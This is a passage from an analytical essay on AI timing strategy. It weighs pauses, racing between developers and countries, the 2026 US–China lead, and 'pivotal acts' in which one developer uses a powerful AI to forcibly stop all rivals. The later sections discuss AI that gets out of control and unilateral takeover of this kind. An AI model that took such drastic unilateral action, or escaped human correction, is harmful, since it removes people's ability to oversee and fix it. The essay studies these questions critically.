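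He warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. Pausing too early could use up people's willingness to pause later. Development could move to military projects, secret programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends. Governments might also never lift the pause, or might build a powerful system of control to enforce it.

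In the models, a pause is useful only if r stays high and h stays low while it lasts. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the deployment risk from 20% to 18%, and a permanent ban would forfeit everything that success could bring. Then the pause is a mistake if its chance of becoming permanent is above about 2.4%, even ignoring the background hazard. The limit would be higher for someone who values the centuries humanity might live through without superintelligence.

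Bostrom thinks these dangers are smallest when the leading developer pauses alone and uses up some of its lead, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer and would carry more of the dangers on his list, and a global prohibition would have the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

### Only people alive today

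Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his tables favour launching at once in many cases, and reaching AGI faster in many more. They leave out the loss of everyone who might live later.

In a comment on the LessWrong version, habryka argues that this omission decides the answer in advance. If earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. In the now-or-never model, a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years is indeed enough to justify the gamble.

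Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective as a complete view, but he thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka answers that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring about extinction. He says most politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

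Habryka's argument is stronger than Bostrom's on policy. If r is about 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 19% for someone who cares only about people now alive and about 1% for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Someone who would value success today equally for each of these reasons should wait unless the risk is below about 11%, and giving more weight to survival lowers that limit. Bostrom himself cites his earlier finding that even very long delays could be best from an impersonal perspective if they reduce existential risk.

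Another commenter objects that death is not the worst possible outcome, because whoever controls a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model leaves this possibility out, because it gives life after a successful launch a positive value. A patient who thought the operation might leave them in endless pain would accept less risk than one who feared only death.

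### The patient's consent

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, argues that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes. People want their children to have happy lives, and they want the world to continue and remain understandable to them. Bostrom's model counts only the length and quality of their own lives, as if a social planner could schedule the operation without asking them.

Bostrom answers that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He considers concern for relatives, but expects the wish to protect one's children, which favours waiting, to roughly cancel out the wish to save one's parents, which favours hurrying.

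This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but the analogy is still flawed. A heart patient chooses for one person, whereas a launch would put about eight billion people at risk, and they have good reasons to want different things. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of about 48%, and someone with sixty years left should accept about 13%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. Any launch date would still impose a risk on many people who would reasonably refuse it, and whether anyone has the authority to do that is a separate question from how large the risk should be.

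### One launch or many

All of these models treat deployment as a single event. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a gradual series of advances and deployments, but he uses a single launch to make the problem's structure clearer and expects his points to apply to a gradual arrival too.

Conclusions about a single launch carry over to a series of launches if the series ends in safety. Ten successive systems that each carry a 2% risk carry a combined risk of about 18%, and if the tenth ends the danger, a single launch with that combined risk is a reasonable approximation of the series. A series may be safer than one launch, since people can stop if the early systems behave badly.

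The acceptable risk can be much lower if the series of launches never ends. If newer systems continued to add a 2% risk of extinction every year after the first successful launch, people would live for another 48 years on average instead of 1,400. The now-or-never limit would drop from 97% to 17%, and the limit with safety progress of 10% a year would drop from 19% to 3%. If the continuing risk were only 0.1% a year, the two limits would be 93% and 18%, almost the same as if the danger ended completely. Bostrom's results can therefore hold even if vigilance is needed forever, but only if it keeps the yearly risk far below the ordinary death rate.

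## Does racing to a safe end state reduce total risk?

If the danger from AI will end once technology reaches some safe level, getting there sooner seems to leave less time for something to go wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this idea for technology in general and conclude that faster progress usually lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged. But their result is about speeding up everything together. A race between companies or countries mostly speeds up capability, and it gives the racers a reason to skimp on safety.

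### Less time at each dangerous level

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level has its own dangers and protections, and humanity passes through every level once. The risk from each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there, so doubling the speed of progress halves cumulative risk.

Suppose humanity faces 30 years with a hazard of 0.1% a year, then 50 years at 1%, and then no more danger. The cumulative hazard is 0.53, which gives a 59% chance of survival. If humanity passes through both stages twice as fast, at the same annual hazards, the total falls to 0.265 and the chance of survival rises to 77%. Hurrying is therefore better in this model, but it might well look like a mistake to the people living through it, because they would enter the dangerous stage after 15 years instead of 30 and spend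 the next 15 years facing ten times the risk they would otherwise have faced.

If cumulative risk is infinite, a catastrophe is eventually certain, with or without a temporary acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make cumulative risk finite. For instance, if the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology, improving technology by a fixed amount each year reduces the hazard too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. Doubling the level of technology every 50 years reduces it fast enough. Stopping progress would keep the hazard at its present level and make a catastrophe eventually certain.

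Speed can still affect when the catastrophe happens. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.01% now but would be 1% at every later level, humanity would last 10,000 years on average if it stopped at the current level and about 100 years if it moved on. Someone who expects the danger never to fall therefore can't justify hurrying as a way to survive, and may have a strong reason to stop.

### Richer societies buy more safety

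Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the hazard could fall by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to make society safer, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying for pandemic detection. Poor societies do little of this because they need the consumption and have less to lose. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The hazard can therefore rise and then fall, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

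In their illustration, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but halving the share of potential income that people consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption the same can therefore halve its hazard. With technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard rises from about 0.1% a year today to just under 0.2% in 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

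A sudden leap of ten years of progress would skip a decade of risk at slightly over 0.1% a year. That reduces cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard by 2.6% in every future year would achieve the same small gain.

The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth at least as much as the last, the planner never spends enough on safety to give humanity a chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that each doubling is worth less than the last, which fits most of the estimates they cite.

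The safe future in this model requires people to keep spending on safety forever. With the values in the illustration, the share of potential income that people consume eventually falls by about 1.2% a year, halving every 58 years, and the rest goes on safety. If people ever stopped this spending, the hazard would jump higher than it had ever been. The model therefore supports hurrying towards the safe future only as long as safety spending keeps growing faster than the danger.

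### When safety work keeps its own pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the simple result holds only if every cause of risk and safety speeds up together. If safety work doesn't speed up with technology, faster technology can be disastrous. Suppose that technology alone would double the hazard every 50 years, and safety work alone would halve it every 25. Together, they halve the hazard every 50 years. If the hazard starts at 1% a year, humanity has a 49% chance of surviving forever. If companies speed technology up so that it doubles the hazard every 25 years, while safety work continues at the same pace, the hazard stays at 1% a year and the chance of surviving forever falls to zero.

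AI safety probably includes some work that speeds up with the technology and some that speeds up much less. Better AI systems can help researchers find flaws in other systems, but they do much less to speed up legislatures, treaty negotiations and the training of inspectors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that it may be better to support some technologies, such as vaccines, and discourage others, such as tools for engineering pathogens, than to speed up or slow down all of them.

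Bad policy can also overturn the result. The model's planner weighs the benefits of consumption against the risk to everyone, but an AI company that releases a system early keeps much of the profit and bears little of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down lowers cumulative risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy on existential risk is far from optimal. In the model, faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the result is not an argument against regulation.

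### When speed itself is dangerous

The argument for speed is weakest for transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 0, speed doesn't affect the hazard rate, and all of the risk is state risk. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so cumulative risk stays the same. In general, doubling the speed multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ − 1).

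The table shows what this means for a stretch of progress that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe at normal speed, before any change in policy.

| ζ | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed | Ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 20% | 15% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 20% | 27% | 51% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% | 36% | 89% |

ζ is 1 in Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, and Gan also assumes this when he says that slowing AI down leaves transition risk unchanged. For AI, ζ could easily be higher. If developers release five generations of a system in the time they now take to release one, they have less time to learn from each generation's failures before building the next, and the same few researchers must check all five. Nobody has measured ζ, and people disagree about whether to hurry partly because they disagree about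 its value.

Good policy can make speed less dangerous. Once the planner has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). Here β measures how strongly the hazard responds to cuts in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the illustration, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the limit rises from 1 to 5. This result assumes that one safety measure covers many experiments, as monitoring sewage for new diseases would. It would not apply to equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous, with or without good policy. If ζ is above zero, stopping completely is safest, but slowing down may not reduce risk.

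### What a race does to safety

Racing can speed up a country's technological development, but it also changes how the technology is developed, because competitors can get ahead by being careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

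Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

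s = μ/(en).

If e and μ are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. A team in a crowded race has little to lose by being careless, because it will probably lose the race anyway.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| μ | Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
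|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Merging teams would usually reduce the danger, but here it would increase it slightly.

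Teams are also safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because the leader can't tell that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. If teams do know their own capability, it can be safer for them to know their rivals' too, provided enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than capability. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. With two teams, a μ of 2 and full knowledge, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

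When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity therefore makes the leader as safe as doubling its lead would, so trust and a large lead are partly substitutes. Adding teams makes the leader less safe on average, because the average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows.

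The model leaves out any danger that humanity faces while waiting for AI, so it can't show whether a slower race would be better overall. It also assumes that the race ends when the first team finishes. This makes winning extremely valuable, which is why teams take such large risks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, instead describes competition between the United States and China as a continuing contest, with no point at which one side has conclusively won. If that is right, losing one round matters less, so there is less reason to take risks to win it. Believing that the danger will end with the first superintelligence can therefore make the race to build it more dangerous.

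### The argument for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth model, has also argued for speed on different grounds. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He wants the United States and its allies to reach it well before China, partly to prevent a dictatorship from making its rule permanent and partly for safety.

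The safety argument for racing depends on the leader being far enough ahead to slow down. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and thinks developers may need to delay for six months in the middle of it or devote much of their computing power to safety research. Developers with a two-year lead could delay for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, they would fall four months behind, so he expects that they would not delay at all.

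He considers a treaty fanciful, at least at first, because a country that broke it could quickly gain an overwhelming advantage. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Until then, he acknowledges, a rival that fears permanent defeat may try to sabotage the leader's data centres.

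This is an argument for a large lead rather than for going faster. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is for better security at American laboratories, so that China can't steal their algorithms and models. That would lengthen the lead without speeding anything up. If both sides went twice as fast, a lead that now takes six months to close might take only three. The leader would then have less time for safety work, even with the same lead in capabilities.

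*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay published on the EA Forum, objects that by describing AI as a contest for national survival, Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity's security. In terms of the race model, the objection is that Aschenbrenner's argument raises enmity, *e*. A policy that doubled both the American lead and enmity would leave the leader no more careful than before.

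### How large was the lead in 2026?

In May 2026, Anthropic said that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that tighter limits on chip sales and on copying American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

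Other accounts describe a much closer contest. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

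These figures could both be right. If the best models are close to the maximum score on a test and improve by only 6% a year, a 3% gap is a six-month gap. Months are more useful for someone deciding how long to pause, but the figure in months is still an estimate from tests on released models, and is weak evidence about models that either side has not released.

A lead of six or seven months is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. The six-month delay he suggests would use up nearly all of it. Bostrom recommends pauses of a few months to several years after a fast approach to AGI, and only the shortest would fit within that lead.

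A single American company can't use the whole national lead to pause, either. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. If the leading American company paused alone, its domestic competitors might overtake it long before a Chinese company did. To use the full six months, the American companies would have to pause together, which requires an agreement between them or a government that can impose the pause.

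A leader that pauses for a month may lose less than a month of its lead. 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help, and Anthropic says they rely on smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Followers that learn from the leader's models will slow down when the leader stops releasing new ones. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in restrictions on them, but if it is right, a six-month lead could allow a pause of more than six months.

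A country that gains a lead also won't necessarily use it for safety. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason not to regulate the speed of development.

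Her objection seems strategically right to me, whoever is ahead. A plan to use a lead is only a plan to go faster unless it specifies in advance how many months would be enough and what the leader would do with them.

### Should anyone hasten the final phase?

People also argue for speed because they think the most useful safety work will only be possible near the end. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes defines endgame safety as work that researchers do just before or after someone builds AGI powerful enough to get out of control. He agrees that such work is unavoidable, since nobody can check the code of a system that doesn't exist yet, but he denies that this is a reason to reach that stage sooner.

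He argues that bringing it forward by some number of years is like having every safety researcher hibernate for that long and then go back to work. They would be better off using those years and then doing the endgame work as well. He also rejects saving resources for the endgame. Researchers will know more about AGI by then, but they will be short of time, because someone less careful may be about to deploy their own system. New concepts can take years to develop and longer to win acceptance, and hiring ten times as many people does not speed this up tenfold. Researchers might also discover that the whole approach to building AGI was wrong when it was too late to start again.

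A commenter on the essay objects that few people hold the crude view that the endgame should come soon merely because endgame work is important. In response, Byrnes added a more sensible version, that endgame work is more likely to succeed if it happens early. For instance, computing power may be scarcer now than it will be later, which would slow progress near the end. He doubts this because he thinks there is already more than enough computing power for a rapid takeoff once someone knows how to build AGI.

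Another commenter gives a different reason for an early endgame. Suppose AI systems will soon do most research, and one of the three organisations with the best models works mainly on safety. Roughly a third of the automated research might then be on safety. If five more organisations that care little about safety catch up over the next two years, that share would fall to an eighth. The argument depends on the systems being able to do useful safety research before they become dangerous, which the commenter considers one of the main points in dispute.

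Suppose AGI built today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, ordinary research lowers that risk by 10% a year, and a year of testing the finished system would lower it by 70%. Building now and testing for a year leaves a risk of 15%. Waiting five years before doing the same leaves about 9%, and at a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the wait adds only about half a percentage point. Byrnes is right in this case, because testing the finished system is still possible after the wait and brings the same benefits.

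But if rivals catch up during those five years, the leader may not have time for the year of testing. Without that testing, the risk would be about 30%. On these figures, waiting is better unless it adds more than about a 28% chance of losing the testing year. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether the leader is losing the freedom to pause, and policies that preserve that freedom weaken the case.

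### When is safety most expensive?

A developer with a limited lead also has to decide when to use it. The safety tax is the extra cost of building a system safely rather than as cheaply as possible, and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* is about when it peaks. The tax is probably low for weak systems, because their failures do limited damage. It should be much higher for systems that could cause a catastrophe but that nobody can yet trust to do safety research. If developers get past that point, trustworthy systems might do most of that research, and the tax could fall again.

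If the tax has a single peak, a developer should save its lead for that peak, roughly as Aschenbrenner proposes with his delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Developers may not recognise the peak when they reach it, though, and Byrnes's point about time still applies, since extra money and computing power at the last minute can't replace research that needed ten years. If each new generation of systems brings another peak, a developer that uses its whole lead on the first will have none left for the second unless it can rebuild it in between.

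## When would one decisive act be justified?

A lead lets a developer slow down only until its rivals catch up. Researchers at MIRI considered a more drastic option, in which the leading developer uses its first powerful AI system to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This is the best-known example of a pivotal act, a single large action meant to move humanity off a dangerous path for good.

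### MIRI's earlier strategy

MIRI's 2017 plan was to end the acute risk period with a limited AGI and solve the remaining problems afterwards. MIRI chose this order because it thought that people who rushed irreversible decisions about the long-run future would make catastrophic mistakes. It wanted the AGI to have only the capabilities needed for the task, since each extra one would make the system harder to align. The project building it would need strict secrecy, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety. MIRI described this as the most likely way for things to go well, but it wasn't trying to build AGI itself and believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

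According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term "pivotal act" spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people learned it from context. The word "pivotal" originally covered any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using "pivotal act" only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. The definition is deliberately narrow, to stop people from calling merely useful work decisive. It doesn't mention force, and one example given with it is an AI that makes fast-running digital copies of fifty researchers, who could then do decades or centuries of alignment work before anyone else caught up. But most of the debate has been about one developer forcibly stopping all the others.

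In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the pivotal act as a test for alignment research. In his view, a method is good enough only if it could align a system powerful enough to stop everyone else. His usual example is a system that could disable all the world's AI chips. He doesn't advocate this, and says he chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He would accept a system capable of a pivotal act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, though he thinks anyone who achieved that could probably reduce the chance to below 5% with slightly more effort.

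Under Binder's formula for acceptable risk, if safety research reduces the risk of extinction by 50% a year, a 50% risk is worth taking only when the hazard from waiting is also at least 50% a year. Yudkowsky thinks the hazard is about that high, because he expects some other developer to destroy the world within months or a few years.

The case for one developer acting alone has four premises:

1. The danger will end only if someone stops everyone who might build an unsafe AGI.
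2. Ordinary politics can't do this in time.
3. A single developer can do it, with the help of a powerful AI.
4. The result will last.

### Does someone have to stop everyone?

Chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving, so Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five more will be able to. If all the most powerful developers held back, weaker ones would still gain that ability later, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

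Suppose six developers each have a 10% chance a year of releasing an AI that kills everyone. The combined risk is 47% a year. An agreement that stops five of them reduces this to 10%, but the sixth is still more likely than not to cause a catastrophe within seven years.

The case for one decisive act assumes that a single unsafe AI is enough to destroy the world. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes plans for pivotal acts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), largely accepts this assumption. A commenter who doesn't accept it suggests that the leading developer's safe AI could protect people directly, deter attacks and help rivals reach agreements, without shutting anyone down. The commenter concedes that attackers often have the advantage and that a careful developer might fall behind less careful ones.

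A similar exchange took place in the comments on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), a post by Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. His colleague Rob Bensinger asked what would happen once ordinary people could train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer. A commenter answered that governments and companies would still have much stronger systems, so they could contain such an AGI after someone had built it.

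If the commenter is right, the world can tolerate a few careless developers as long as the defenders stay ahead. Carl Shulman similarly expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI. But if one unsafe AI can defeat all the others, stopping almost every developer only delays the danger. Nobody has shown which is true, so Yudkowsky's premise is much less secure than his confidence suggests.

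### Is ordinary politics too slow?

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first developer to build a safe AGI should therefore use it to attack the others. He says it is a fallacy to assume that the developer has to do everything itself at the last minute. A company close to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those people can then help bring in regulation.

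One commenter replies that this isn't a fallacy, and that people who favour pivotal acts are just much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions to act on it. Telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. Another commenter suspects that many of them expect a pivotal act to fail too, but think regulation is even less likely to work.

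The commenters are right about the logic, since the argument is valid once it assumes that politics will fail. Critch's point is then that this assumption needs evidence, and MIRI itself has become less sure of it. After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI judged that governments were more likely to act, and it now calls for an international halt. MIRI also says that by 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky both thought people should find ways to increase human intelligence before trying to align AGI. That view rules out the limited AGI that the 2017 plan depended on.

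A third commenter points out that political and technical ability can also partly replace each other. Someone who could build a perfectly safe superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and an all-powerful ruler would need no special technology, but any realistic plan needs some of both. The commenter adds that a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic changes officials' priorities without making them more competent, so it helps most when someone has already prepared detailed proposals. Critch welcomed this framing.

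### Could one developer do it safely?

*AGI Ruin* argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, because an AI that is safe only because it is weak would also be too weak to stop everyone else. The builders would have to run a system that could kill everybody and rely on its design to prevent this, as nuclear reactor operators rely on the reactor's design to prevent a meltdown. Critch agrees, and this is one of his main reasons for not wanting any single institution to attempt a pivotal act.

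A pivotal act therefore carries the same kind of transition risk it is meant to end, and the developer has to accept that risk while rivals are close behind. In 2026, American companies were only about six or seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and probably closer than that to each other, so no developer seems to have had the long lead that MIRI's 2017 plan required.

Bensinger suggests a gentler version, in which an AGI produces fast-running copies of excellent human thinkers, who monitor other AGI projects and intervene only if one becomes dangerous. The commenter who disagreed with him about home computers finds this much more reasonable than destroying chips, but doubts that an AI could produce the copies early enough. Copying a brain would probably require experiments on real brains, and a dangerous AI might arrive before anyone had done them.

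### What the intention does before anyone acts

Planning a pivotal act can do harm even if nobody carries it out. Critch argues that a company with such a plan would have to hire people who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary. Other organisations would then be reluctant to work with it. As the company grew, its staff would suspect newcomers of disloyalty, and if it built a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could respond. Managers would also have to worry that an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day turn on their own.

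Because staff change jobs, rivals would probably hear about the plan, and they might fear for their physical safety as well as their business. Critch expects this to make them more desperate to finish first and more willing to take risks. In terms of the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the plan raises enmity, and therefore the chance of disaster, because a company that expects the winner to shut it down by force has more to lose from coming second.

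The side effects of preparing a pivotal act matter more when politics has a better chance of succeeding. Suppose politics has a 20% chance of stopping everyone in time, and a prepared pivotal act has a 10% chance of working if politics fails. If preparing the act has no side effects, it raises the overall chance of success to 28%. If it frightens governments and developers so much that the political chance falls to 8%, the overall chance is only about 17%, which is worse than not preparing. But if politics had only a 2% chance, preparing would be worthwhile even if it reduced that chance to zero, because the overall chance would still rise to 10%. The two sides can therefore agree about the side effects and still disagree about the plan, because they give politics different chances of success.

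Bensinger worries more about making the idea of a pivotal act disreputable. He argues that if there is even a 10% chance that one will turn out to be necessary, the stigma leaves humanity worse prepared for that case, and that people who have never been able to discuss pivotal acts openly would be more dangerous if they had to improvise one. This is a good reason to let researchers study pivotal acts, but it doesn't answer Critch's objection to a developer that intends to carry one out.

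Another commenter thinks the intention hardly matters, because a developer with an aligned AGI would ask it for advice and be talked into or out of a pivotal act, whichever was best. But rivals would have to believe that the AGI was aligned and that its makers would listen to it. The harms Critch describes would also begin years before there was an AGI to ask.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer with good motives may still misjudge whether an act would help. Suppose ten developers could each carry out a pivotal act that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the act needed the support of at least six of the ten, the chance of it happening would be about 0.015%.

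When any member of a group can act for everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. One over-optimistic developer can launch an unsafe AGI alone, so the curse is also a large part of the case for a pivotal act, which would use one unilateral decision to prevent many others.

Developers can reduce the problem by taking each other's judgements seriously. Suppose three developers are each right 90% of the time, and before they looked into it, the act was as likely to be good as bad. If one favours the act and the other two oppose it, the chance that it is good is only 10%. Sometimes the two opponents are both wrong for the same reason, such as a commercial incentive to ignore the danger. But a lone supporter that was badly wrong would probably make that argument too.

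Giving everyone a veto would cause the opposite problem. If the act were beneficial and each of the ten developers had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, requiring unanimity would block it 65% of the time. A majority vote would do much better in both cases, provided the developers' mistakes are independent and there is time to vote.

### Critch's pivotal process

Critch agrees that humanity may need a large change of direction, but he doesn't think it has to come from a single actor. He calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each carry out part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet, together with a network that can shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies designed, built and installed different parts.

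He expects a process to be safer because the world would change gradually. He also expects it to be easier to start, since it wouldn't alarm everyone or require a company full of people willing to attack their competitors. He admits that it would involve many difficult coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replies that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asks who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to join. This reply is strong because dividing the work among many institutions doesn't make the resulting powers smaller. But it does let more people object or withdraw before those powers exist, which is much of what Critch wants.

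Bensinger objects that a process with more steps has more ways to fail, and that delay is dangerous because careful developers are probably slower already. He distinguishes a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. For example, when American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the potential harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing led to far more harm.

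Whether extra participants weaken a plan depends on whether it needs all of them. If a process needs ten countries and each has a 90% chance of doing its part, the process has a 35% chance of success. If any eight of the ten are enough, the chance is 93%. The value of gradual persuasion likewise depends on whether every developer must be persuaded. A commenter in the debate with Bensinger suggests considering processes that might bring a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If a fifth of the remaining holdouts changed their minds each year, about 11% would still be holding out after ten years. That would be a great achievement if the world can defend itself against a few careless developers, but it would not end the danger if one such developer is enough to destroy the world.

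### Would the result last?

Stopping every AGI project once would not remove the knowledge of how to build AGI, or the wish to build it. When a commenter on So8res's post objected that safety is an ongoing process, Bensinger largely agreed. He wrote that a pivotal act fails if it merely delays disaster, so it has to halt the spread of AGI indefinitely. He accepted that this would be an ongoing process, but said it would begin with a single fast action.

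If someone has to enforce the result of a decisive act for ever, the world still needs permanent vigilance, as defined earlier, and the act only determines who keeps watch. Any technology that one careless group could use to destroy civilisation would also require permanent vigilance. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes this situation.

MIRI's 2017 plan requires less than this, since the enforcement has to last only for a stable period while people solve the alignment problem properly. The longer that period is, the more likely the enforcers are to lose control or abuse it. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the arrangement has a 90% chance of lasting ten years but only a 61% chance of lasting fifty.

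Solving alignment would not necessarily end the need for enforcement, either. People would know how to build a safe AGI, but someone could still build an unsafe one through carelessness or malice. The danger would be over only if safe systems could then defeat unsafe ones without exceptional effort. But if defence can be that strong, it is less clear that anyone had to stop everyone in the first place. The argument works if defence is weak now and becomes strong during the stable period, which is possible but needs separate support.

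The enforcers could hand the job to an AI system, which might make lapses rarer. People would still have to keep watch if they kept the power to correct it, and if they gave up that power, nobody could fix a mistake in the rules they gave it.

Soares agrees that a small group shouldn't decide humanity's future. He thinks it should stabilise the world and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress, because locking in today's values would be as tragic as if the Romans had locked in theirs. He expects people who are capable of solving alignment to be willing to do this, partly because the researchers he knows already worry about it. But because of the unilateralist's curse, the group that acts may well be the one most confident in its own judgement. And if the stable period lasted fifty years, most of the people in power at the end would not be those whose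 character Soares had vouched for.

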